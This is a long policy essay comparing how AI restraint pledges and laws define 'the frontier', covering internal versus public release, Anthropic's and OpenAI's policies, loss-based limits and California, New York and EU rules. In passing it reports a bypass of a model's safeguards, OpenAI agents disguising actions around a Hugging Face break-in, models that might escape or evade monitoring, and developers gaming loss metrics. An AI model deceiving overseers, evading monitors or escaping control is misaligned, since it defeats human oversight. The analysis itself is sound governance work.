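The AI Futures note accepts much of this. It argues that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over the following one to five years, and is probably harmful in the long run, because society learns to deal with AI partly by using it. It tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training, since the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But Anthropic was also trying to prevent less severe but still serious harm, such as widespread attacks on hospitals or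 banks, and the case for a short delay is much stronger when such harm is counted.

Delaying release also stops competitors from using the model in their own research or distilling it. The author thinks giving competitors this access is plausibly the biggest drawback of early release, since it would speed up AI development and shrink the leader's lead, but guesses that the benefits of early release are larger. That judgement is hard to check. A smaller lead helps prevent concentration of power, but it may also leave the leading company less time to pause for safety work.

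### How a release-only rule widens the gap

Suppose a rule forbids companies from releasing anything stronger than the best public model but lets them train whatever they like. A company that builds a stronger model can't sell it, so its most valuable remaining use is research. The rule does nothing to slow progress in the most capable models that exist, and it may push the company to put more effort into in-house AI research.

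A rule that requires tests only before release has a similar but weaker effect, because a company can avoid the tests by not releasing the model. The note raises the concern that several existing laws, and proposals to make developers liable for harm, could delay releases in this way without affecting internal use.

Companies already have their own reasons to keep research models in-house. Delaney and colleagues expect them to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release such models, half thought companies would keep them internal, and only a fifth expected a public release.

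The need for revenue, however, pushes companies toward release. Commenters on *Model access for third parties* doubted that companies could keep growing without selling better models, and a company that earns less can buy fewer chips for research. Still, holding back a release has not so far meant slowing development. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly when it disclosed its in-house Model 2 in August.

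Governments can also widen the gap between the most capable model that exists and the most capable one released. On 12 June the United States imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that the government had learned of it. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had been lifted and that it would begin restoring access the next day. According to the AI Futures note, the controls might have delayed some internal use, but not development.

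Checks on internal use can reduce the incentive to keep models in-house, because a company faces those checks whether or not it releases the model. In January 2025, METR proposed that companies at least test models for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company now requires an alignment test before broader internal deployment. Lehane also promises that OpenAI will slow or stop development, as well as deployment, when it cannot make a system safe enough.

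### Two developers over two years

Suppose two companies each have a public model that scores 150. Company A keeps training at the usual pace, gaining two points a month, but waits a year before releasing each model. Company B slows development to one point a month and releases each model at once.

Suppose also that a model scoring 174 can do enough AI research to double its developer's pace. For simplicity, assume that neither company learns anything from the other's models.

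| Month | A's best in-house model | A's best public model | B's best model, in-house and public | Existing frontier | Released frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 6 | 162 | 150 | 156 | 162 | 156 | 6 |
| 12 | 174 | 150 | 162 | 174 | 162 | 12 |
| 18 | 198 | 162 | 168 | 198 | 168 | 30 |
| 24 | 222 | 174 | 174 | 222 | 174 | 48 |

After two years, both companies' best products score 174, so a customer would see little difference between them. But company A has had a model that good for a year and has used it to build one that scores 222. Company B is only now reaching the level at which AI doubles its pace, and the public gets that model at the same time as its staff.

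If the main worry is AI research, a promise not to advance the released frontier would restrict the wrong company. Company A keeps the promise because it never releases anything better than the best public model. Company B repeatedly breaks it, although it develops AI half as fast as A at first and a quarter as fast by the end.

If A kept to its schedule, the public would also face a sudden jump six months later, when A released the model scoring 198. The released frontier would rise by 24 points in that half-year, after rising by only six in each previous one. The AI Futures note warns of such jumps because people would have had no chance to prepare with models of intermediate strength.

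If A had released everything immediately, the gap would have been zero, but both frontiers would have been at 222. Criminals and competitors would have had a much stronger model, and B could have used it to speed up its own research. If A had slowed development as B did, both frontiers would have been at 174. B could not lower the existing frontier at all by slowing down on its own, because A was ahead throughout.

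### Releasing a model before using it for research

The AI Futures note goes further in a footnote, proposing that when a model can do all or nearly all AI research, the company should release it publicly before using it for research in-house. A company that delayed the release would then have to delay its research use too, so it could not build a private lead by waiting. The footnote adds that a model too dangerous to use might also be too dangerous to train, because it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

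The author raises the objection that a company may learn whether a model is trustworthy by using it internally first, but would prefer companies to try it in lower-stakes work than AI research. That seems reasonable, but some faults might appear only during long research projects, in which case the public would have the model before anyone had found them.

Misuse is a more serious problem. A model that could automate AI research would probably also be very good at hacking. Mythos Preview was not that capable, but it shows what could go wrong with an early release. If Anthropic had made it public on 24 February, when staff began using it, attackers would have had it eight weeks before Mozilla released its 271 fixes for Firefox. Filters could reduce this danger, but Anthropic needed until June to launch Fable 5 with them.

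A company could also satisfy the rule but defeat its purpose by releasing a version that filters out some AI research, as Fable 5 does, and keeping the important ability to itself. Without that filter, though, every competitor would get an automated researcher on the same day. The rule would need to define research use carefully, including whether writing training data counts.

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, another LessWrong post, proposes sharing models with competitors instead of the public. Once a company used a model internally, it would have to give researchers at other AI companies access. If the model were very good at coding, a rival might combine it with better scientific data and overtake the company that had paid to build it. Developers would then have less reason to invest in automating AI research. Rival safety teams, and possibly independent evaluators,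 could also look for faults in the model.

This would give criminals much less than a public release would. But the post concedes that it would probably speed up overall progress in the short term by helping slower companies compete again. Companies might also charge rivals absurd prices or give them weakened versions, and the US government currently lacks the technical capacity to check. Companies would still want better coding models, because customers pay for them.

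Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) favours a more modest approach. Companies would share much more information about their models, submit to independent audits and publish overall performance figures, while academic and civil-society researchers would get funded access. The public would know more about upcoming models, and competitors would not automatically get a new research tool. This would mainly make the developer's lead less secret, since the developer would still have the strongest model largely to itself.

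## Which frontier existing pledges and laws refer to

Pledges and laws about frontier AI seldom define the frontier. Readers have to work out what a company must do from each text's baseline and trigger, which vary a good deal. Anthropic's early statements compared Claude with products on the market, but its current policy compares it with what competitors have built or will soon build.

### Anthropic before and after Claude 3

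Anthropic's clearest public statement on the subject dates from March 2023, when it explained that it had deployed Claude only once the gap with the public state of the art had narrowed. It therefore compared Claude with released models when deciding when to release it. But Anthropic was describing a past decision, and it did not promise to decide the same way about later models.

Some people recall hearing a firmer promise in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern has given a similar account. Anthropic never published such a commitment, so the evidence for it is people's memories of conversations. The commitment does fit the company's reputation around 2022.

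If Moskovitz remembered the wording correctly, the pledge restricted only launches, so Anthropic could still train any model and use it in-house. The word "meaningfully" allowed small advances. The wording does not specify which models made up "the frontier", which became important in March 2024.

That month Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and described it as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Its announcement compared Opus with models customers could already buy. Opus scored 86.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely above GPT-4's 86.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Opus scored 50.4% and GPT-4 scored 35.7%. Anthropic acknowledged that others had reported higher scores for a newer version of GPT-4 with better prompts. Even so, Opus probably advanced the released frontier, at least in science, and anyone who had relied on the promise Moskovitz remembered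 had some reason to feel let down.

Opus may not have advanced the frontier if unreleased models count. OpenAI released GPT-4o ten weeks later, so it may already have had a comparable model in-house. Anthropic could have defended the launch on this basis, but it would have had to guess at a competitor's unreleased work.

Anthropic did not go back to keeping its products behind the best on the market. In June 2024 it advertised Claude 3.5 Sonnet as outperforming competitors' models. In November 2026 Amodei acknowledged a conflict in the company's strategy. A leading company has more influence over how carefully others work, he wrote, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. That may well be true, but these past choices don't establish when the company would hold back again.

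### The promise to pause

Anthropic made a more formal promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks first published in September 2023. It promised to pause training if its models became dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards than it had in place. This condition did not depend on how its models compared with other companies' models. A model with a dangerous ability needed the safeguards even if every competitor had an equally dangerous one, and the best model in the world did not need them if it was harmless.

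The promise also applied well before release. Anthropic had to test for dangerous abilities whenever a model's effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, had grown fourfold, which could happen in the middle of a training run. It also had to test after every three months of post-training improvements, an interval it later extended to six months.

According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version of October 2024 kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But a footnote in that version introduced an exception under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, even if that developer had not released anything. The reason given was that Anthropic's own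 contribution to the risk would then be small.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations if its competitors don't.

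Readers found the new text unclear on whether Anthropic could still choose to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it remained free to stop development whenever it thought appropriate. The policy requires a delay in only two situations, and both depend on what competitors are doing.

### How Anthropic decides that it leads

Both situations involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the company's rate of progress. If more computing power and better methods each normally make training three times as effective in a year, together they make it nine times as effective. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, making training 81 times as effective.

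The policy sets out the first two cases in this table, and the other two follow from its conditions.

| What Anthropic knows about competitors | What it must do if it has a highly capable model |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none of them will soon develop one | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
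| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| At least one competitor will soon have one without adequate protection | No required delay |
| Too little evidence to tell | Probably no required delay |

Anthropic's policy refers to models that competitors have *developed* or will soon develop, whether or not they release them. This baseline, the existing frontier plus a forecast, makes Anthropic's commitment easier to satisfy. If one rival had an in-house model as strong as Anthropic's, Anthropic would not be in the lead and would not have to delay, even if the best competing product were a year behind Anthropic's in-house model.

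Anthropic does not define "soon" or "significant lead" in months or points. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who implements the policy, judges what the terms mean. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A commitment that needs clear evidence about competitors' secret work will therefore rarely apply.

Judging by its stock-market filing, Anthropic may already be close to meeting the first half of the condition. The second half looks much harder to meet, because it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model. OpenAI has said that its GPT-6.2 Astra model reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. The two companies' thresholds differ, but Anthropic could hardly have such evidence now. It could therefore have the strongest model in the world without having to delay anything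 under this commitment.

### In-house models in Anthropic's risk reports

The policy also requires a public Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all of Anthropic's released models, but it must cover an in-house model only if that model could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition. If, between reports, the company determines that an in-house model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

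Anthropic does not have to cover an in-house model in the report just because the model could help with chemical or biological weapons. That is reasonable for misuse by the public, who cannot use the model, but it leaves out misuse by employees or by someone who steals the model. Anthropic also does not have to cover a model that it has trained but that staff are not using, so it could store the weights of a very capable model without reporting on it.

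For updates between reports, Anthropic compares a new model with those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Claude Mythos Preview joined this baseline in April 2026, when hardly anyone outside the company could use it. The baseline excludes secret models, so Anthropic can't avoid publishing an analysis of a new model by pointing to a stronger one it hasn't disclosed.

### Marginal risk as a choice of baseline

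A developer can also choose a baseline without mentioning the frontier, by discussing marginal risk. This is the risk that a model adds, given what other people already have:

marginal risk = chance of catastrophe with the model − chance of catastrophe without it

The result depends on which other models are assumed to be available in the world "without it". Suppose a group has a 1% chance of making a biological weapon with no AI, 3% with the best public model and 6% with a company's new model. A rival has an equally helpful model in-house. Releasing the new model adds five percentage points of risk compared with having no AI, and three compared with having only the existing public models. If the company assumes that the group could use the rival's in-house model, releasing its own adds no risk.

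That assumption would be a mistake, because the group has no access to the rival's model. In-house models matter more for loss of control, since a rival about to automate its research may create much the same danger whatever anyone else does.

Even with the right baseline, marginal risk can make a serious danger look like nobody's responsibility. Suppose two companies each have a model that creates a 10% risk of the same catastrophe, and having both makes it no more likely. Each company can correctly say its marginal risk is zero, because the other's model would create the same danger anyway, even though the whole 10% would disappear if both stopped.

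Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable assumes that Anthropic's actions don't affect what its competitors do. If a launch by Anthropic leads another company to rush the release of a stronger model, some of that company's risk was avoidable, and the comparison understates Anthropic's marginal risk.

The policy includes some safeguards against careless use of the argument. If Anthropic decides that the industry's total risk is high but continues partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and explain any benefits of advancing the frontier. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic has also committed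 to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

Other companies have similar provisions. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could lower its safeguards if it confirmed that another company had developed *or* released a dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to say so publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. It would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe but not enough to enable it. A dangerous model could stop meeting the "uniquely enable" test once somebody else had an equivalent.

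### Limits proposed in late 2026

In 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic began to support limits that would apply to several companies at once. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki signed the July letter that asked for the tools for a slowdown, and both companies endorsed it within hours (Fortune, 2026). Some people in the industry attributed the two companies' training pauses that summer to the letter, although the pauses came after incidents involving the companies' own models.

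On 22 November Pachocki proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as asking for "a first limit on development".

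This limit would apply during training. A model's loss falls as pretraining continues, so a developer could watch it and stop in time. Pachocki also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and to test each other's safety arguments for them, "by the time they are first used". That would apply at internal deployment, so neither proposal depends on a release. The limit is a fixed level of loss, so a company could not excuse itself by pointing to a stronger competitor.

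Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He did not name this range as the limit, but it gives an idea of how soon a limit might be needed. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. At OpenAI's recent rate of improvement, 0.156 a year, its models would enter the range after about two and a half months and reach its bottom after four. At the rate before February 2026, they would take almost a year and a half to enter it.

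The same numbers would not work for Anthropic. Its best models already have losses of about 0.23, partly because they use many more tokens per word, as Davidmanheim points out. This seems fixable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily prepare one dataset for testing every company's models (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

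Kaplan shares the aim of preventing "recursive self-improvement without human oversight" but sees three problems with loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises them:

- Loss misses what models learn through reinforcement learning, so the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
- A developer could adjust training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model, and could therefore avoid the limit at almost no cost.
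- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues give a simple example of the second problem, a model trained never to write the letter Z. The model might be extremely capable, but its average loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any correct token containing a Z. Auditors would notice that at once, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed how it divided text into tokens, or trained its model to predict several tokens at a time, for reasons that might be legitimate.

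Another difficulty is that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among Anthropic's objections. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could leak or steal the unused methods, or that a company could apply them all at once if the limit ended and quickly catch up to where it would have been without the limit. They would prefer to restrict research into pretraining methods too. They still conclude that a loss limit would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would delay some dangerous models and give companies a first standard to improve.

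Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring the first two requires a finished or nearly finished model, so limits based on them would usually take effect before internal use or release rather than during pretraining. The third depends on how staff use a model in-house, so a company could exceed a limit on it without releasing anything.

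On 30 November Altman and Brockman made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes its two principles. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before progressing past each capability threshold. The limits are relative to human ability, so the strength of competitors' models makes no difference. The word "progress" suggests that the limits apply to development, but the principles do not specify whether a company passes a threshold by training a model, using it or releasing it. Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh for a starting point, but a company could not yet check whether it complies with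 the proposal.

Amodei's legislative proposals, published the same day, combine several triggers for regulation. He notes that Anthropic has long supported mandatory risk assessments for *commercially released* models, but he also wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which could happen entirely in-house.

### California, New York and the European Union

Existing laws mostly require companies to assess and report risks. None of the three main laws forbids a company from building a model more capable than its competitors'.

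California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, and it has additional duties if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The definition does not depend on other companies' models, so a model keeps its status even after dozens of better ones have appeared.

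SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to someone outside the company. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it does so. But large developers also have duties for models they have not released. Their published safety frameworks must explain how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review their safeguards before extensive internal use, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months.

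SB 53 also applies a form of marginal risk. The law does not count harm from information that a model provides if the same information is publicly available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that the information was already available.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deployment included a company's own use of a model, apart from purposes such as training and evaluation, so the ban could have applied to a model that was never released. The bill also covered some models that developers made with much less computing power by distilling a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed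 the ban and replaced much of the bill with text close to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

The EU AI Act comes closest to defining the frontier by comparison with other models. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to any whose capabilities match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add models below that level. The Act does not count models as general-purpose if they are used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The baseline therefore seems to be models on the market, although "recorded" might also cover an unreleased model with published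 scores.

| Law | Operations used in training | Main trigger | Duties for in-house use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Giving outsiders access | Assess catastrophic risks and send summaries to the state |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Giving outsiders access | Largely the same as in California |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, or designation by the Commission | Placing a model on the EU market | Unclear if the model never reaches the market |

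OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the EU rules. Signatories must complete a full assessment of the most serious risks before they put a model on the market. They also run lighter tests at suitable points during development, such as after a certain amount of computing or when more people get access. The code therefore also covers training and internal use, but mainly for models that a company intends to sell.

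### Frontier models that the law does not call frontier

The computing thresholds became more controversial on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that McCandlish clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts that stage too, so leaving it out cannot explain the low totals.

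McCandlish's statement covers *most* of the *released* models. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that the Mythos and Fable models may be above the threshold, and guesses that the models below it include several versions of Opus. The statement also doesn't cover Model 2 or anything else Anthropic keeps in-house.

If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, it is still a frontier developer in California and needs a safety framework. But for a Claude model below the threshold, however capable, SB 53 does not require a transparency report, and its provisions on internal use do not apply. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, so the public loses little as long as Anthropic keeps doing so. A less open company that trained its models as efficiently could legally tell the public much less.

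A model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train would exceed the EU's threshold sixfold but fall outside California's definition. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower their threshold for large developers to 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. He also thinks regulators should look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. He is probably right, because a computing threshold catches fewer capable models each time training methods improve. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

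IT之家 also reports that McCandlish said reliance on the 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This is less certain, since Anthropic does not have other developers' training figures. A lower threshold might not have covered the incident either. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and the break-in caused neither. A model's deception of its own developer can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did disguise some of their actions, but whether that meets this test is debatable.

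### What internal use can escape

Kwon and Casper examined American and European rules as they stood in 2025 and found several ways in-house systems could escape the oversight lawmakers intended.

The EU AI Act, for example, is unclear about which internal models it covers. An explanatory passage excludes models that a company uses for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Suppose a company never sells its strongest model but uses it to write training data for the one it does sell. A regulator could call the in-house model essential to the product, while the company could reply that customers never use it. The models that contribute most to speeding up research are the most likely to have this unclear status.

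Many duties also require an assessment at a particular moment, such as a launch, that an in-house system may never reach. Even California's quarterly summaries leave gaps. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and a period that short could fall entirely between two summaries. A regulator might then learn about an in-house model only after staff had used it to help build the next one.

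Kwon and Casper also point to the difference between what companies and regulators know. California receives summaries of a company's own assessments, so if the company tests an in-house model badly or underestimates what it can do, the summary will contain the same mistake.

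## Which definition a restraint condition should use

Someone drafting a restraint condition could choose from at least five kinds of rule. The table names each one and gives wording that a company could adopt.

| Rule | Clause |
|---|---|
| Strongest-anywhere | We will not train a model more capable than the strongest model any other developer has, released or not. |
| Known-model | We will not train a model more capable than the strongest one that another developer has released or publicly described. |
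| Release | We will not release a model more capable than the best one the public can already use. |
| Split | We will not use a model for AI research if it is stronger than any of ours that outsiders have reviewed, until they have reviewed it too, and we will not release a model stronger than the best public one until outsiders have tested its safeguards. |
| Threshold | We will not train, use or release a model above a stated level of ability without the safeguards that level requires, whatever other developers have. |

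The strongest-anywhere and known-model rules could restrict release instead of training, but they would then restrict very little.

Under the split rule, the company compares a new model with its own reviewed models for in-house use, because a better research tool speeds up the company's work regardless of what rivals have. For release, it compares the model with public ones, because a criminal gains little from a product no better than those already on sale.

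### Six tests

A rule should track the risk it is meant to limit, and a company should be able to tell whether it is complying. It also matters whether outsiders can check compliance, whether the rule rewards secrecy, whether it binds the company in the lead, and whether it loosens when a rival advances.

| Test | Strongest-anywhere | Known-model | Release | Split | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
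| Follows the risk? | Only the risk of reaching a dangerous ability first | The same, less accurately | Misuse and imitation | Research acceleration and misuse | Any risk with a measurable danger level |
| Can the developer know? | No | Roughly | Roughly | Yes | If its tests are good |
| Can outsiders check? | No | Only with access | Yes | The release half, and the in-house half with access | Only with access, until release |
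| Rewards secrecy? | Yes | Yes | Yes, by favouring in-house use | Less | Less |
| Binds the leader? | Yes | Yes | Only its releases | Yes | Only above the level |
| Loosens when a rival advances? | Yes, even in secret | When the rival announces it | When the rival releases it | Only the release half | No |

The strongest-anywhere rule has the most obvious flaw, because a company doesn't know what models its rivals have in-house. An evaluator with access to several companies could tell it whether anyone has a stronger one. But even a yes or no reveals something about rivals, and a company that learned it was behind might hurry to catch up.

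The known-model rule avoids guesswork but discourages openness. Publishing in-house results already has a downside for a company, as Mowshowitz acknowledged when he thanked OpenAI for releasing its pretraining losses. Under the rule, publishing such results would also allow the company's competitors to train stronger models.

If every developer obeyed the strongest-anywhere rule exactly, the existing frontier would stop rising, because nobody could be the first to go higher. Scores are too imprecise for exact compliance, so the rule would need a margin, and a margin would let the frontier rise. Suppose two companies both have models scoring 186, and each may go two points above the other. One trains a model scoring 188, which allows the other to reach 190, and so on. Under the release rule, a single company could repeat these steps alone, because its own last product counts as part of the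 public frontier.

Freezing the baseline on a particular date would stop later releases from raising the limit. For example, the rule might allow two points above the best public model as of 1 December 2026. Anthropic does something similar in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It considers whether a model could replace rare experts whom a team would otherwise need, and suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

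Without a frozen baseline, rivals decide how fast the limit moves. A company that promised in 2025 to do no better than OpenAI on pretraining loss could have expected the limit to fall by about 0.02 a year. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times as fast in early 2026, so the promise would have loosened at that faster rate.

### Developer A trains a model scoring 190

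Suppose developer A has an in-house model scoring 186 and a public one scoring 179, much like Anthropic in December 2026. Developer B has a public model scoring 178 and an in-house model whose score developer A doesn't know. Developer A trains a model scoring 190, uses it in-house for six months and then releases it with safeguards.

In the first version of the case, B's in-house model scores below 190, and nobody releases anything else during the six months. In the second, B secretly has a model scoring 192. The threshold is 188 in both, and all five rules take effect just before A starts training.

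| Rule | When A triggers it | What A must do | If B secretly has 192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest-anywhere | At training | Not train the model | A never triggers it |
| Known-model | At training | Not train the model | No change unless B reveals its model |
| Release | At release, after six months | Keep the model in-house until the public has one as good | No change |
| Split | At the first use for AI research, and again at release | Wait for a review, then for tests of the safeguards | No change |
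| Threshold | When the model passes 188, probably during training | Have secure storage, monitoring and filters ready for each step | No change |

The release rule lets A use the model for research for six months but then forbids the release, however good the safeguards are. Meanwhile, the gap between A's best model and the best public one grows from 7 points to 11. If research acceleration is the main danger, the rule applies six months too late.

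It might never apply if B kept improving its products. B's public model would need 12 more points to reach 190. At 29 points a year, the fastest recent estimate for Anthropic's models, that would take about five months, and A could release its model on schedule without exceeding the released frontier. At the older rate of 13.6 points a year, it would take almost 11 months. A's obligations would therefore depend on how quickly B improved its public model.

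With B secretly at 192, the strongest-anywhere rule no longer restricts A, although A has done exactly the same things. A's model would speed up its research just as much, and a thief could still steal the weights. The only change is that A is less likely to be first to a dangerous ability. That matters to someone who thinks the leader alone determines when such an ability arrives, but neither A nor anyone trying to enforce the rule would know that A was behind.

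If B then announced its model, the known-model limit would jump from 178 to 192. That is six months to a year of progress, depending on the trend, and A would be allowed all of it on the day of the announcement.

### Waiting before using a model for research

Anthropic has adopted a rule that resembles the in-house half of the split rule. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's commitment to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before applying it to research on making future models more capable. Amodei also wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend.

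The quoted commitment does not define "the frontier". If it means Anthropic's own best model, a company in A's position would wait in both versions of the case. If it means the strongest model anywhere, A would not have to wait when B had 192. The first reading is more likely, because Anthropic tracks its progress against its own models, but the commitment would be clearer if it specified this.

For A, 14 days is about 8% of the six months of in-house use, while 60 to 90 days is between a third and a half. But a wait slows research less than one might expect from these figures, because A's staff can keep using the model scoring 186. Suppose that model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 1.8 times as fast. A 14-day wait would then set A back by 1.4 days of research at the pace without AI, and a 90-day wait by nine days. A wait would delay research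 more if the new model were a much better researcher than the old one, which is also when a review would be most valuable.

Häggström finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes there are six more generations of models before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI from taking control. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by 84 days, on the generous assumption that the company made no other progress while waiting. By the same calculation, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months.

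He is right that the 14-day rule would do little to slow development. Its main use is to give people time to examine a model before it helps build another, and two weeks is short for that. OpenAI did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, even though the first warning signs appeared about six weeks earlier.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This delay probably slows the existing frontier more than the 14-day wait does, unless researchers use the time to find better training methods. The delay is also easier to understand because it doesn't involve comparing models with any frontier.

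### The case for one simple rule

If a company can make only one promise and wants people to believe it, the release rule is the best candidate, because outsiders can test a public model within days. Kwon and Casper list several sources of information about a released system, including user reports, researchers' analysis, media coverage and scrutiny from competitors. In-house use produces none of these. A promise about in-house use that nobody could check might do harm if it reassured governments that would otherwise demand access.

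A simple rule also leaves less room for interpretation. California and New York expect large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. Two companies could use a model equally heavily and disagree about whether they needed a review. They would be much less likely to disagree about whether a product was on sale.

The release rule makes particular sense for misuse. *Beware delaying public deployment* mostly argues against holding back releases, but it accepts that the best strategy against misuse in the near to medium term may be never to release a model more capable than those already released, so that defenders keep as large an advantage as possible. This would take discipline and cost a company a lot of money.

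METR compares testing before release with crash tests for cars. It thinks an approach centred on pre-release testing would make sense if most of the danger came from malicious users or mass adoption. METR does not believe this, but someone who does can reasonably prefer the simple rule.

The release rule could also be a first step toward restricting internal use or development. The AI Futures author thinks delaying public release might lead to such delays, but hopes that people who support the rule for this reason will admit it, at least to themselves. The risk is that everyone settles for the release rule, and companies spend the following years building stronger models that it does not cover.

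### The case for separate limits

In the worked case, a rule strict enough to stop A's research at the start would also stop A from training a model it might later release safely. A rule on release alone would not restrict the research. Separate limits on research and release would let A train the model, have it reviewed before it does research, and sell it once the filters work.

The limits can also be at different levels. The AI Futures author argues that an AI system would need to be more capable to take over from inside a company than after a public release, which might justify a higher limit for in-house use. A reader replied that takeover by in-house models is still a much greater risk. With two limits, people who agree about misuse but disagree about takeover could agree on one limit and keep debating the other.

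Conditions for release can vary by ability too. The same author thinks biology probably favours attackers more than cybersecurity does, but that refusals can block dangerous requests in biology while hindering defenders less than they would in cybersecurity. The release half of the condition could therefore require strict refusals in biology and vetted access in cybersecurity.

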